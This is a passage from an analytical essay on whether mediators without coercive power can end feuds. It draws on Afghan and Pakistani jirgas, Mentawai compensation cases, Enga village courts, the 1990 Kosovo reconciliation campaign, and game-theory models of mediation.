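In *Building a Post-War Justice System in Afghanistan*, the Afghan criminologist Ali Wardak says that the elders' collective decision binds the parties, and he traces the elders' authority to their personal qualities, social status and knowledge of custom. He gives less attention to punishment. The economists Benson and Siddiqui (2014), in *Pashtunwali*, named after the Pashtun code of honour and customary law, argue that Pashtuns produce both law and community defence without a state. Their claim is about coercion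 by a central authority, but a village without one can still coerce a man by burning down his house. A people who can defend themselves against an army could also send armed men to the house of a family that defies a ruling.

The deposit is a milder kind of coercion, since each side agrees to it in advance and can lose only what it handed over. But a deposit worth less than the disputed property may not be enough to enforce a ruling. Suppose a man has seized a field worth 100,000 afghanis and deposited rifles worth 30,000. If he thinks he can hold the field by force, he still gains by defying the judges, unless disgrace and the danger of revenge outweigh the remaining 70,000. So the judges need a large deposit when the stakes are large, which is what Barfield reports. Poor families may find it hard to provide one.

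Some of Zadran's cases show how little a jirga could do to a family that would not settle. In 1968 a fight over a tiny plot of land left one man lame. Several jirgas failed to end the dispute, because a man with a broken bone may prefer to inflict the same injury in return. The injured man's relatives kept trying to lame someone on the other side. In another case a thief died in prison after his victim, a landlord, had reported him to the police. The thief's relatives demanded revenge or compensation from the landlord, and the dispute was still unsettled about twenty years later.

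These failures do not refute the account on Irenees, which is about families that break a ruling, not families that never let anyone make one. The harsher sanctions may also belong to other tribes or other times. Barfield does mention permanent exile as the worst punishment a stateless community could inflict, worse than death, because it cut a person off from everyone he knew.

Barfield says that communities pressured reluctant disputants by threatening to take them to the government courts, whose officials were often corrupt and slow. Officials also often found customary law the best way to deal with trouble in their districts.

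"Jirga" is therefore best treated as a name for at least three things. Two elders who persuade neighbours to forgive each other are mediators in the same sense as the Nuer chief. Judges who hold deposits are arbitrators, because a party that rejects their decision can lose its deposit. A village that boycotts a family, expels it or burns down its house is using force, and we can learn little from its success about what a mediator can do without force.

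### Holy men with land of their own

Pashtun landlords win prestige by defeating their rivals, while men of religion win it by settling quarrels so that both sides keep their honour. These mediators generally have no kin on either side.

In Swat, a valley in northern Pakistan, such men could rely on more than their holiness. The anthropologist Fredrik Barth described the valley in the 1950s, where great landowners, or khans, gathered poorer men around them as clients and competed with one another. The saints who mediated between these khans had land and followers of their own. They fit the explanation that successful mediators have power of their own, at least better than the Nuer chiefs, who Greuel had to argue were secretly powerful.

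But a saint's followers may have helped him in more than one way. Barfield says that Pashtun religious leaders in general drew disciples from different tribes and could act as a counterweight to the khans. A khan who defied such a man risked trouble with those of his own people who were also the saint's disciples. That is partly a threat and partly the kind of divided loyalty that Gluckman described. Separating the two would require comparing saints who had large followings in both camps with saints who had equally many followers, all on one side.

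### How much people use jirgas

*Lessons Learned on Traditional Dispute Resolution in Afghanistan*, from the Norwegian research institute CMI, states that Afghans settle the vast majority of their disputes outside the state system, often through tribal elders or councils. Informed Comment (2019), a blog on the politics of the Muslim world, cites research in which Afghans found jirgas and similar councils easier to reach, more trustworthy, faster and less corrupt than the state courts. These opinions compare the councils with courts that were in very poor condition, and they don't measure how often a council's decision held.

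Counts by officials and journalists are no better. The Afghan news agency Pajhwok's *Jirga resolve thousands of disputes, fostering social stability* reports more than 3,500 disputes settled in nearly four years, and its analysts credit cooperation between local bodies and tribal elders. That is about 900 a year in a country whose population Wardak put at 20 to 25 million in the early 2000s. If most disputes really go to elders, 900 a year can only be a small and probably favourable part of them. The article omits how many disputes elders failed to settle and how many broke out again.

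A commission in Khost province, next to Paktia, kept a more useful record. The governor initiated it in 2006 because land disputes were overwhelming his office, and a large jirga set it up that November. A United States Institute of Peace brief gives statistics for its first eighteen months, separating disputes the commission had resolved from those still pending and those it had referred to the provincial court. This record includes unsettled cases, but it leaves out quarrels that nobody brought to the commission.

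### Girls, women and weak families

The most serious objection to the jirga is that people with no seat in it suffer for the peace it makes. One way to end a feud is to give a girl in marriage, a practice Afghans call *baad* and Pashtuns in Pakistan call *swara*. The men of the two families agree on the marriage, and the girl, who has done nothing wrong, goes to live with people whose relative her own family killed.

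Women can suffer from milder rulings too. In one of Zadran's cases, a man had promised his infant daughter to a friend's son but died before the wedding. In 1969 his brother demanded that the friend give a daughter in exchange. The jirga said the families could either make the exchange or have both girls marry outside the tribe, and the friend chose the second option. The friend's son found another wife and his daughter married elsewhere, but the dead man's daughter was still unmarried in the village five years later.

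Informed Comment describes the councils as male-only. Barfield says women play no public role in disputes, although their praise or gossip could decide how people judged a man. But in 1970 a jirga in Paktia heard a woman's complaint that her husband was using her land's water on his second wife's fields. The judges confirmed that her land had first claim to the water, allowed him to take only the surplus, and told him to spend more time with her.

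Some families never get as far as a jirga and enforce their claims themselves. In one of Zadran's cases, a powerful khan shot a man who objected to his ploughing a disputed field. The dead man's family was too weak to take revenge and left the village. Many years later, in 1965, the son, by then grown, killed the khan in a nearby town. The family came home with its honour restored, and relatives on both sides agreed that they were even, though there was no guarantee that the khan's family would not strike back.

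Force could also improve a man's position before the judges. In 1964 a passenger claimed that goods worth 30,000 afghanis had vanished from a truck on which he had hidden them. He and his brother stopped the truck at gunpoint and took its owner prisoner. The jirga in the passenger's village offered him the whole sum if he would swear to his claim, or half if he would not, and the truck owner paid half.

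But rich men did not always win. In 1962 a wealthy and famous man lost a dispute over which of two families had first claim to a bride, even though he had got four members of the rival family jailed. The judges had refused to start until he asked for the prisoners' release. Perhaps they could stand up to him because he had already gone to the government, and its court had sent the case back to be settled by tribal custom.

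The wars after 1978 changed who sat on the councils. *The Clash of Two Goods*, a United States Institute of Peace study of state and non-state justice in Afghanistan, describes how commanders formed their own councils with local notables and how armed strength became a basis of leadership. A commander with a militia can hardly be a mediator without coercive power.

The worst allegations against jirgas in Pakistan are of murder. In July 2025 officials in Rawalpindi opened a girl's grave after claims that a jirga had ordered her death, according to Just Security's page on *Mahwish Moazzam*, a Pakistani lawyer. A council that sentences a girl to death is not settling a dispute between two sides, so the case is a reason not to let councils punish and is less relevant to mediation.

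### Defenders, courts and the Taliban

*The Merits of Non-State Justice* (2014) defends the councils by arguing that Afghans judge them by local experience, and that this matters more to most people than the government's disapproval. Fazli, Maidin and Omoola (2024), in *Jirga in Afghanistan*, call jirga justice swift, accessible and affordable, and look for ways to adapt it. These are real advantages for a family whose alternative is a distant court where they would have to pay a bribe. They do not remove the objection about girls, who did not choose the council and do not benefit from its speed.

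Reformers have tried to keep the councils but limit their powers. Wardak proposed connecting local jirgas to a district court and a human rights unit, so that each could check the others. According to Informed Comment, this idea led in part to a draft law on conciliatory jirgas in civil disputes, which was waiting for the new Afghan parliament in 2019, two years before the Taliban took power. In Pakistan, *Restorative Justice, Policing and Insurgency* (2024) examines the Muslahathi Committees, which combine state and traditional justice. It argues that each system can respect and check the other, but its evidence is only qualitative.

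Pakistan's Supreme Court drew a similar line in 2019. It held that jirgas acting as courts violate the constitution, but allowed them to mediate or arbitrate civil disputes where the parties consent. In practice, applying this distinction in a village depends on whether a family facing a boycott can be said to consent.

The Taliban come from a clerical tradition that looked down on customary law wherever it departed from Islamic law. In the 1990s they abolished the national legal codes as unnecessary. In December 2021, after returning to power, they issued a decree that forbids giving a woman away to settle a feud. By Zadran's figures, women made up about half the value of the compensation that a killer's family gave. If local officials enforced the decree, families would have to replace that half with something else, and would lose the marriage that was supposed to keep the peace. Comparing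 how easily feuds were settled before and after would show how much those marriages had contributed.

### Kurram and the border truces

Recent peace deals in the region involve groups larger than two families, as well as governments with armies. In Kurram, a Pakistani district on the Afghan border, Sunni and Shia tribes have fought for years over land and religion. In November 2024 gunmen ambushed a convoy there and killed more than forty people, and weeks of fighting followed. Elders negotiated in the city of Kohat until both sides signed an agreement on 1 January 2025. The tribes promised to hand in heavy weapons and dismantle their bunkers, and the government was to make sure they did. Three days later gunmen wounded the district's senior official as he prepared the way for a supply convoy. The elders could get the tribes to sign, but they could not control every armed man, and keeping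 the road open became the security forces' job.

A year later elders tried to stop the border fighting between Pakistan and the Taliban government that had begun on 26 February 2026. According to a Radio Azadi report in Dari (2026), 25 elders from the Afghan side and 12 from Bajaur in Pakistan met in Kunar province on 4 May and agreed on a permanent ceasefire. The forces on both sides were to return to their earlier positions, and displaced families could go home. The two governments would be responsible if anyone fired across the border.

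The elders had signed a promise that the armies had to keep. One participant told Radio Azadi that both governments had agreed to it with their own elders beforehand. But the Taliban's spokesman did not answer the station's questions, and Kurdistan24 (2026) reported that his government remained officially silent while Pakistan's foreign ministry welcomed the truces. A government that stays silent can benefit from a truce without admitting that it conceded anything to its enemy, and can break the truce without breaking its word. Hamid Karzai, the former Afghan president, warned that Pakistan wanted Afghans to bypass their own state institutions.

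An encouraging precedent came in April, when elders and religious scholars reopened roads into two districts of Nuristan province that had been closed for nearly two months. An elder who helped arrange the related ceasefire with Chitral, across the border, said in May that it had held without any problem, but he was not a neutral witness and only a few weeks had passed. The local truces did not stop the wider conflict. In October Pakistan's army struck Taliban posts opposite Upper Kurram, a part of the border that the Kunar agreement did not cover. BOL News' *Pakistan Army strikes Afghan Taliban posts after infiltration attempt* (2026) described the strikes as a response to fire from the Afghan side.

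The police sometimes act as mediators. In June 2026, two tribes in Bajaur were close to fighting over who owned a mountain. Pakistan Today's *Police broker ceasefire in Bajaur tribal dispute* (2026) reports that police arranged a temporary truce, after which the tribes agreed to talk. Police have an advantage in such talks that the Nuer chief lacked, because they can arrest people.

Elders did much worse with militants. In January 2026, a local leader in the Tirah Valley, also in northwestern Pakistan, said that the elders had held two jirgas with the militants, that both had failed, and that responsibility had passed to the government (Ul Haq, 2026, *Bara Political Alliance sets course of action over Tirah Valley situation*). The militants do not depend on the valley's families for marriages, help or good opinion, so the elders had little to offer or withhold. In July, a jirga of 24 men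 from all the major tribes negotiated with officials instead, on behalf of displaced families. They agreed that more than 30,000 families would start returning on 10 October, and officials promised to improve security in the valley first (Dawn, 2026, *KP's Tirah IDPs to be sent back in Oct*).

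## Counts and comparisons across many disputes

Some counts, unlike the Afghan tallies of settled disputes, include failed mediations and quarrels that no mediator handled. Such counts exist for thefts and adulteries in Indonesia and for wars in Papua New Guinea. The figures from Kosovo, where a campaign ended most known blood feuds in about two years, are cruder, but the campaigners sought out feuding families instead of waiting for them to come forward.

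### Theft and adultery among the Mentawai

The Mentawai of Siberut, an island off the west coast of Sumatra, grow sago, raise pigs and belong to clans that trace descent through men. An offender often pays his victim in pigs, fruit trees, chickens or cooking pans. According to a common saying, the payment should be twice the value of what the victim lost, half to replace it and half as a penalty. Close clanmates help the offender pay, and the victim's clanmates share what he receives. The payment therefore works much like Nuer compensation, though it is usually for the loss of a pig rather than a life.

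*Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice* (Singh and Garfield, 2022) draws on 199 interviews that Singh held in 2017 with 95 people, including somebody from every household in his main community. He asked about payments they knew of and about offences that nobody had paid for, and he sat in on some negotiations. This produced 444 cases, of which he and Garfield judged 302 reliable enough to analyse.

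They found no case among the 302 in which a third party punished anyone. Only victims, their spouses and their close male-line relatives demanded payment. In four cases an offender refused to pay, so the victim or his immediate family took some of the offender's property. But third parties mediated 108 of the 217 cases with enough information, and the two sides settled the rest face to face. Singh could establish the clan of 72 mediators who held no government post, and 55 of them belonged to neither side's clan.

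A negotiation over a dead cow shows what these mediators did. One man's deer trap killed the only cow in the area, which was worth about ten large pigs. Two local officials from uninvolved clans mediated, though they apparently had no power to enforce anything. The owner demanded two cows, a chainsaw, several pigs and much else. The officials had the trapper's clan start with the cheapest items, which it agreed to. After an hour the two families were shouting about old accusations of sorcery. Once they had calmed down, the officials proposed dropping the chainsaw and one of the cows, and the owner's eldest son accepted because he wanted good relations with the other clan. Because the proposal came from the officials, he could accept it without giving way to the men he had just been shouting at.

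Mentawai people called mediators more often for serious offences, and they called senior elders and shamans more often than other men. They did not particularly seek outsiders. Singh and Garfield compared people's choices with a simulation in which disputants picked elders at random. Disputants from different clans chose unrelated mediators about as often as in the simulation. Those from the same clan may even have preferred a fellow member, though this comparison used only 23 cases. Evans-Pritchard suspected that the Nuer chief's position outside the dominant clan helped him to mediate. The Mentawai evidence suggests that an outsider is acceptable, but not that people need one.

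No payment followed in 51 of 298 cases, or 17 per cent. The odds of payment within a clan were a little over half those between clans. Singh and Garfield conclude that people pay to repair relationships, and that relatives have less need to do so because other ties hold them together. They acknowledge that relatives may also dislike making each other pay. Some of their informants connected payments with ties. One man said he had asked for less because members of his clan had married into the offender's.

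The main weakness for a study of feuds is that Singh and Garfield excluded cases that ended in anything other than payment or non-payment, for example where the victim's side had attacked in return. Their figures therefore cannot show how often compensation prevented violence. The cases are mostly theft, damage and sexual offences, and the sample omits an execution elsewhere on the island that a participant described. Interviews began with payments people had made or demanded, so the true share of unpaid offences is probably higher than 17 per cent. Singh and Garfield analyse when people call a mediator, but they do not test whether calling one made payment more likely.

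Singh and Garfield contrast their results with Mathew and Boyd's finding that third-party punishment was critical to getting men to fight for the group among the Turkana, who are herders in East Africa. The difference may lie in the offence, since a man who deserts a raid harms everybody, whereas a pig thief mainly harms the pig's owner. The Mentawai pattern is not unusual for private offences. Fitouchi and Singh, in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, report that third parties mostly tried to resolve conflicts and rarely punished. Among the Kiowa of North America, third parties punished 6.6 per cent of offences.

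### Guns and village courts among the Enga

In the highlands of Papua New Guinea, Enga clans of 350 to 1,000 people fight wars over land, theft, rape and killings. From about 1850 they ended many of these wars by paying their enemies compensation in pigs and other valuables. They fought with bows and arrows until 1990, when some young men adopted shotguns and military rifles against the wishes of most people. Clans also hired gunmen known as "Rambos". When one elder tried to settle a conflict, armed youths told him, "Get out of here, old man. Your day has come and gone" (University of Utah, *How Tribal Courts Can End War*, 2012).

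Polly Wiessner, an anthropologist who had studied the Enga since 1985, and Nitze Pupu, an Enga law graduate, collected data on the wars of the next twenty years. *Toward peace* (Wiessner and Pupu, 2012) is based on records of 501 recent wars and 129 customary court sessions, along with information on wars before colonial rule. The recent wars killed 4,816 people, about 1 per cent of the population.

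| Period | Mean deaths per war |
|---|---|
| Before colonial rule | 3.7 |
| 1991–95 | 19 |
| 1996–2000 | 17 |
| 2001–05 | 10 |
| 2006–10 | 5 |

The later decline came mainly from wars ending sooner. Between the first and last of these five-year periods, the share of wars with one to five deaths rose from 23 to 74 per cent, and the share with more than fifty fell from 9 to 1 per cent. The number of wars kept rising until about 2009. The figure for the early wars is less reliable than the others because outsiders hardly reached the Enga before the 1950s, so it presumably depends on what people remembered.

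Wiessner gives the customary courts part of the credit. The courts had the state's authority but little force behind them. A 1974 law created village courts, in which elected local leaders served as magistrates and applied custom, with little training or direction from the government. In 1982 a branch called Operation Mekim Save began sending magistrates to arbitrate in wars, and the Enga later added informal "worry courts", where one or two leaders mediated on the spot. Unlike the Nuer chief, the magistrates could order compensation, but the state could hardly have enforced their orders against clans with military rifles, some of which had come from its own police and army. Wiessner says the courts controlled the violence in a way that neither the colonial administration nor the state had managed.

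The courts had existed for years when the guns arrived, and they were still there from 1991 to 1995, when the average war killed 19 people, so something else must have changed before they could succeed. Wiessner names two other causes. People were exhausted and had been driven from their land, and the churches gave them a reason for peace that they could state in public. She says people first tired of war and then took their disputes to the magistrates. If so, the courts mattered mostly because two tired clans needed somebody to arrange a truce and set the compensation in pigs. The provincial government helped pay for the study, so one of its sponsors had some interest in the courts' success.

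The study's figures probably make customary courts look better than they are, compared with the state's. In the state's district courts, only 10 per cent of cases ended in a fine or prison. Most of the others collapsed because witnesses stayed away, or the parties withdrew them and went to an intertribal court. There, 98 per cent of cases ended in a compensation order, a mediated settlement or an agreement to negotiate. But some of those orders may not have been paid, and some of the negotiations may not have led to a settlement. The parties who withdrew their cases had also chosen the customary court, so they were probably more willing to settle.

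Wiessner also analysed 333 customary court cases. According to *Norm violations and punishments across human societies*, third parties in those cases worked mainly to restore relationships, much as they did among the Mentawai. Wiessner and Pupu doubt that this will last as the Enga population grows, because men may refuse to pay compensation for kinsmen they barely know.

### What predicts feuding across societies

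Anthropologists have also compared whole societies by coding ethnographies for whether people feud, how they marry and who governs them. Otterbein and Otterbein (1965) found feuding most likely where descent passes through men, people marry outside their own group, and sons stay near their fathers after marriage. In such societies, the men who would avenge one another live near one another, while their sisters marry into other groups.

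This fits part of Gluckman's argument that divided loyalties restrain feuds, since men who live among their own kin have fewer neighbours on the other side. But their sisters and daughters have married into the other side, and these marriages evidently do not stop the feuding. Perhaps living together restrains feuds more than having in-laws does. The Nuer fit neither idea well, since their male-line relatives were often scattered and they feuded anyway.

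According to Broadstreet, a blog on historical political economy, Ericksen and Horton's 1992 study of vengeance by kin groups compared 192 societies and found a strong correlation between blood revenge and the absence of institutionalised justice. This is close to what one would expect, because people who can take a killer to court have less need to kill him. We can learn little about mediators from this correlation, since a society with a leopard-skin chief and no court may count as having no institutionalised justice.

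A useful comparison would have to code mediators separately from judges. Koch and Sodergren draw this distinction in *Political and Psychological Correlates of Conflict Management*, dividing procedures with a third party into adjudication, arbitration and mediation, and those without one into negotiation, coercion and avoidance. Even with good codes, the presence of mediators may not predict much, because they are so common. Singh and Garfield cite an earlier analysis of 59 mostly non-industrial societies in which resolving conflicts was the most common job of leaders, found in 78 per cent of the societies. Feuding societies often have mediators because they feud, so a simple correlation could make mediators look like a cause of feuding.

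Compensation raises the same difficulty. A custom of paying for deaths may reduce revenge, or it may exist only where revenge is a real danger. The codes also depend on books like *The Nuer*. A coder who enters "compensation: yes" for the Nuer relies on a customary rate, though Evans-Pritchard could not show that people regularly paid it. Adding more societies does not correct such errors.

### The Kosovo campaign

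According to an estimate in Clark's *Civil Resistance in Kosovo*, a history of Kosovo's Albanian movement, blood feuds kept as many as 17,000 men there more or less confined to their homes in the late 1980s. Custom forbade their enemies to kill them at home. Kosovo was then a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, within Yugoslavia. Feuds killed 15 people in 1989, some of them students, and a group of students from the town of Peja asked a new human rights council for help. The council turned to Anton Çetta, a folklorist who knew the villages and their customs well.

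From 2 February 1990 the campaigners, about 500 students and intellectuals, visited feuding families every weekend. They often needed several visits, including at least one by Çetta or another elder, before a family would forgive a killing. One activist recalled in Oral History Kosovo's *Blood Feuds Reconciliations* that a dying old man chased them away with a stick, but they insisted until they got inside. The men of the family had to agree, but Çetta said that sisters, aunts and mothers sometimes made the decisive argument when he was out of the room. Most families also had a son or daughter at school who disliked the custom.

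Albanian customary law allowed a feud to end with a payment or a guarantor, but the campaign asked for neither. At a public ceremony, the victim's family shook hands with the killer's and forgave the death in the name of the people, the youth and the flag. A family that took no money could not look as if it had sold its dead, and it yielded to the nation rather than to its enemy. This saved face even more clearly than when the Nuer family accepted cattle to honour the chief. Nobody owed anything after the handshake, so nobody could default.

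Political events made national unity a convincing reason to reconcile. In 1989 Kosovo's assembly had voted under duress to give up the province's autonomy, and in January and February 1990 police violence killed at least 32 people. Çetta asked families whether they didn't have other problems, and whether it wasn't important for Albanians to live united. On 1 May 1990 a crowd gathered for reconciliations at Verrat e Llukës. The Yugoslav state agency put the crowd at 100,000 people, and the organisers guessed 500,000 (Braithwaite 2016, *Was this the biggest restorative justice meeting known*). When the authorities banned large gatherings that August, the campaigners held smaller ceremonies behind compound walls and sometimes pretended to be going to a wedding.

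An earlier campaign suggests that the threat from Serbia mattered. In 1970, soon after Kosovo's Albanians had gained more self-government, elders gathered thousands of people at two meetings, one of them in Montenegro. They promised to boycott anyone who kept up a feud and declared that taking revenge would now be shameful, but the feuds continued. The later campaign also had more educated young people to draw on, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

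The published totals for the 1990 campaign mostly agree once differences in what they include are taken into account. Clark gives about 1,000 feuds over deaths, 500 over woundings and 700 other disputes, such as those over water. Raif Musa, an activist who kept notes for his district, told Oral History Kosovo that the campaign had reconciled 1,530 "bloods" by May 1992, which is close to Clark's total for deaths and woundings. Prishtina Insight, a news site, reports more than 2,000 conflicts, which is close to Clark's total for all three categories.

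Nobody can now check these totals case by case. Pritchard (2014), in *Albanian Law and Nation-Building in Northern Albania and Kosovo*, explains that the organisers designed a standard form for each dispute but could not make local councils fill it in. Serbian forces later destroyed or seized many papers. Activists sent the books collating the councils' reports to a remote valley for safety, and people there were reluctant to help her find them. She obtained 99 documents from the council in the small municipality of Shtime, mostly about land, debts, fights and broken marriages. They show that the council ordered compensation in some disputes, especially over business debts and divorces, despite the campaign's rule against it. Only two of the documents concern deaths, both in traffic accidents, so they do not contradict the claim that families forgave killings without payment.

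Pritchard also found that written records put pressure on families. People did not want the council to record them as uncooperative, because that meant disloyalty to the national cause. The campaigners could not punish a family that refused, but refusing put its good name at risk when almost everyone around it supported the movement. Çetta said that they could not force anyone, and a few families did refuse.

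The local council in Gjilan reported in 1998 that it had settled 541 of the 778 disputes brought to it in six years, or about 70 per cent. These were quarrels of every kind, not just feuds. Mediation failed in the other 30 per cent, even with wide public support.

The campaign's later effects are harder to establish. Clark says it almost eliminated the tradition for a time, with only a few isolated incidents later. Marsavelski, Sheremeti and Braithwaite argue in *Did nonviolent resistance fail in Kosovo?* (2018) that it reduced feud murders and that Kosovo came out of the war of 1998–99 with comparatively little violence. But feuds returned. IWPR's *Blood Feuds Revive in Unstable Kosovo* cites a local human rights council's count of about 40 feud murders between the end of the war and late 2003, and blames weak law and order. That is roughly nine a year, compared with 15 in 1989. A UN development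 official later estimated three high-profile cases a year from 2004 to 2009.

These numbers suggest a partial relapse after the war and then an improvement, although different people counted by different rules. They also do not separate murders that reopened feuds families had forgiven in 1990 from murders that arose from new killings. If the murders reopened old feuds, the pardons were weaker than they looked, but if most arose from new killings, the pardons held and the campaign did not change how people reacted to the next killing.

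The people closest to feuds may also miscount them. When the UN investigator Philip Alston visited neighbouring Albania in 2010, he concluded that civil society groups and some media had inflated the number of feud killings, according to UN News' *UN rights expert sounds alarm over ‘blood feuds’ and domestic violence* (2010). Groups that reconcile feuds have a similar reason to overstate how many they have ended. *Kosovo*, a report on blood feuds in Kosovo from 2010 to 2013, notes that there were no statistics. It cites one observer who thought feuds had increased "a bit" and two organisations that saw no increase.

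Families still forgive killings by the same procedure. Prishtina Insight's *Malaj family forgives murder, respecting age-old Albanian tradition* (2016) describes two fathers who shook hands before almost 100 people, ten months after a relative of one had killed the other's son. The 81-year-old who brokered the handshake said there were nine other cases in a single village.

### How far the counts escape selection

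Mediators may get mostly the disputes that were ready to settle, and each of these counts deals with that problem differently. The Mentawai sample includes disputes without a mediator, but Singh and Garfield do not compare the outcomes of mediated and unmediated disputes. A simple comparison would be unfair to mediators anyway, since people called them for the more serious offences. The Enga figures cover all known wars, so the magistrates could not improve their record by avoiding hopeless ones. The Kosovo campaigners sought out families who had not asked for help, and by Clark's account they reconciled nearly all of them.

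In Kosovo and among the Enga, however, mediators succeeded at a time when whole populations had become readier for peace, so the selection problem is one of timing rather than of which families chose mediation. The Enga village courts could be used to test for this if they opened or became active in different districts in different years. If the courts helped end wars, wars should have shortened first where the courts started first, whereas exhaustion would have followed the course of the fighting.

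The counts narrow the choice among the five explanations. They somewhat weaken the enforcement explanation, at least if the enforcers are supposed to be neighbours. Nobody outside the two families punished a Mentawai offender, yet more than four in five offences in the sample ended in payment. The victim's relatives may still have been a threat, but the sample excludes the cases of counter-attack that would show how serious that threat was.

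The studies give some support to explanations based on social ties and saving face. Mentawai disputants pay compensation less often when they are related, and Kosovo families gave up revenge and took nothing in return when they could say they did it for the nation. The Enga history fits the idea that a third party helps two sides coordinate, since the same kind of court failed while young men with rifles preferred to fight but succeeded once most people wanted to stop. The studies provide the weakest test of the idea that mediators have hidden power. Mentawai disputants favoured shamans and senior elders, but the figures cover only whom people asked to mediate, not whether those men settled more disputes than others would have.

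## What game theory says a mediator without force can do

The field accounts and the counts don't establish whether mediators changed what families did or only presided over settlements that would have happened anyway. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can show whether a mediator without force could change the outcome between two sides who care only about their own interests, and what he would need to do so. It can't show whether mediators in real feuds did this, because it supplies no facts about feuds.

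### Saving face as arithmetic

Some made-up numbers illustrate the face-saving explanation. Suppose that compensation is worth 40 to a dead man's kin, and that fighting on is worth 25 after allowing for the men they might lose. If they take the cattle directly from the killer's family, they lose honour worth 20. That leaves 20, which is less than 25, so they refuse. If they hold out until the chief threatens to curse them, they lose honour worth only 5 by giving way. That leaves 35, so they settle.

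Payment in instalments can undo this. If the killer's kin hand over half the cattle now, and the family thinks the other half has only a 20 per cent chance of arriving, the payment is worth 20 plus 4, or 24. Subtracting 5 for the loss of honour leaves 19, so the family goes back to fighting. A guarantor who raises the chance to 90 per cent makes the settlement acceptable again.

| Terms | Worth to the family | Choice, if fighting is worth 25 |
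|---|---|---|
| No chief, full payment | 40 − 20 = 20 | Refuse |
| Chief's threat, full payment | 40 − 5 = 35 | Settle |
| Chief's threat, half now, the rest with probability 0.2 | 20 + 4 − 5 = 19 | Refuse |
| Chief's threat, half now, the rest with probability 0.9 | 20 + 18 − 5 = 33 | Settle |
| Guarantor but no chief, half now, the rest with probability 0.9 | 20 + 18 − 20 = 18 | Refuse |

When payment comes in instalments, neither the chief nor the guarantor is enough alone. The chief's settlement holds only if the second half is at least 50% likely to be paid. According to Evans-Pritchard, the Nuer had no guarantors, so fear of attack by the bereaved family had to make payment that likely.

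In the example with full payment, the chief changes the outcome only for families that value fighting at between 20 and 35. A family below that range would take the cattle without him, and one above it would refuse even under his threat. Evans-Pritchard wrote that a chief could succeed only if both parties wanted the affair settled. The chief can still matter in such cases, because a family in the middle range wants the cattle but would lose too much by taking them unless somebody threatens it.

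Those 15 units of saved honour may come from what the neighbours learn. A family that accepts the first offer shows everyone that it had little desire for revenge, which may invite the next attack. If every family refuses until the chief lifts his spear, they all give way at the same moment, and the neighbours can't tell which ones were eager for revenge and which were reluctant.

### Hiding who is weak

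A mediator can also conceal one side's weakness from the other. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two sides in a dispute over something they could divide, where war would destroy part of it. Each side is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. Two equally matched sides would do equally well in a war, while a strong side would get more by fighting a weak one than by peacefully taking half.

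As an example that fits the model's assumptions, suppose the prize is 100 cattle, of which a war would destroy 20. Equally matched sides can expect 40 each from fighting, while a strong side can expect 60 against a weak one, which can expect 20. Each side has a 40 per cent chance of being strong. A strong side then expects 52 from war (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), so it would reject an equal split of 50 each. Asking the two sides how strong they are would not be enough, because a weak one would gain by claiming to be strong.

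By the formulas of Hörner and colleagues, the best a mediator can do is to meet each side privately, keep the answers confidential, and then follow this plan:

- If both say they are weak, he proposes 50 each.
- If one says it is strong and the other weak, he proposes 60 to 40 three times in four, and 50 each the fourth time.
- If both say they are strong, he proposes 50 each with probability 3/8. Otherwise he gives up, and they fight.

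Either side may reject a proposal and go to war. A strong side that hears "60" accepts, since it could get no more by fighting. A strong side that hears "50" cannot tell whether its opponent is weak or strong. Given the probabilities, the two are equally likely, so war would bring it 50 on average. That is the same as the offer, so it has no reason to fight. If the mediator always revealed the opponent's strength, the strong side would insist on 60 against every weak opponent.

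A weak side has no reason to lie either, because it averages 47 whether it answers honestly or claims to be strong. Claiming strength would sometimes win it 60, but it would also risk facing a strong opponent after the mediator has given up. So the mediator must sometimes walk away when both sides claim to be strong. If he always found them a settlement, every weak side would claim strength.

An arbitrator whose decisions bind both sides would use a simpler plan. He would award a strong side 57.5 against a weak one. The strong side would then know that its opponent was weak and would rather fight for 60, but the binding decision would prevent it. The mediator reaches the same average by sometimes offering 60 and sometimes 50. Under both procedures, war breaks out one time in ten, always between two strong sides. Hörner and colleagues prove that, throughout their model, the chance of peace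 is the same with or without the power to enforce.

If the two sides talk directly, neither can hide its weakness from the other. A strong side then receives 60 every time it meets a weak one, which makes lying more attractive to the weak, and the talks have to break down more often to keep them honest. The war risk rises to about 13 per cent. The size of the mediator's advantage depends on how common strength is:

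| Chance that a side is strong | Peace if nobody discloses anything | Peace after honest direct talks | Peace with a mediator or an arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 86% | 86% |
| 40% | 60% | 87% | 90% |
| 45% | 55% | 85% | 93% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When each side has a 30 per cent chance of being strong, the mediator's best plan conceals nothing, so it brings no more peace than direct talks. If one side is strong and the other weak, he proposes a 60 to 40 split seven times in eight, and the rest of the time he gives up and they fight. Two strong sides always fight. At 50 per cent, a strong side is so likely to meet another strong one that it accepts half without a mediator. Between these points he can cut the risk of war by half or more. The figures for direct talks assume that both sides make one honest statement at the same time. Hörner and colleagues show that mixing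 truth and lies cannot make such talks as effective as mediation. They also simulated a second round of talks and found no improvement, but they cannot rule out that much longer conversations would do better.

The equality between mediator and arbitrator holds only if the disputants can refuse to go before the arbitrator. A court that could force them to attend would always prevent war by awarding each side half, without asking any questions. So the theorem compares a mediator with a Bedouin judge, whose authority begins when both sides agree to a hearing, and not with a state.

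In the model, mediators also have the least to do where ethnographers found them most successful. Men in one Nuer village could see how many cattle and grown sons a neighbour had, and custom fixed the compensation. Strength must have been harder to judge between distant sections, where the chief hardly ever succeeded. A bereaved family could still hide from its neighbours how badly it wanted revenge, and hidden feelings of that kind lead to a different result.

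### When talk through a mediator adds nothing

Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*, examine disputes in which each side is unsure how much a war would cost the other, or how much the other cares about winning. They prove that a mediator who knows only what the disputants tell him can achieve only what they could achieve by talking to each other. This holds regardless of whom he favours, how often he travels between them, or whether he keeps secrets.

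Their main example can be illustrated with a prize of 100 cattle and a 40 per cent chance that A wins the war. War would do damage worth 10 cattle to A and either 10 or 50 to B, with equal chances, and only B knows which. A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights. If the damage to B would be 10, fighting is worth 50 to B (an expected 60 cattle minus 10), so it accepts a demand of up to 50. If the damage would be 50, fighting is worth only 10, and B accepts a demand of up to 90.

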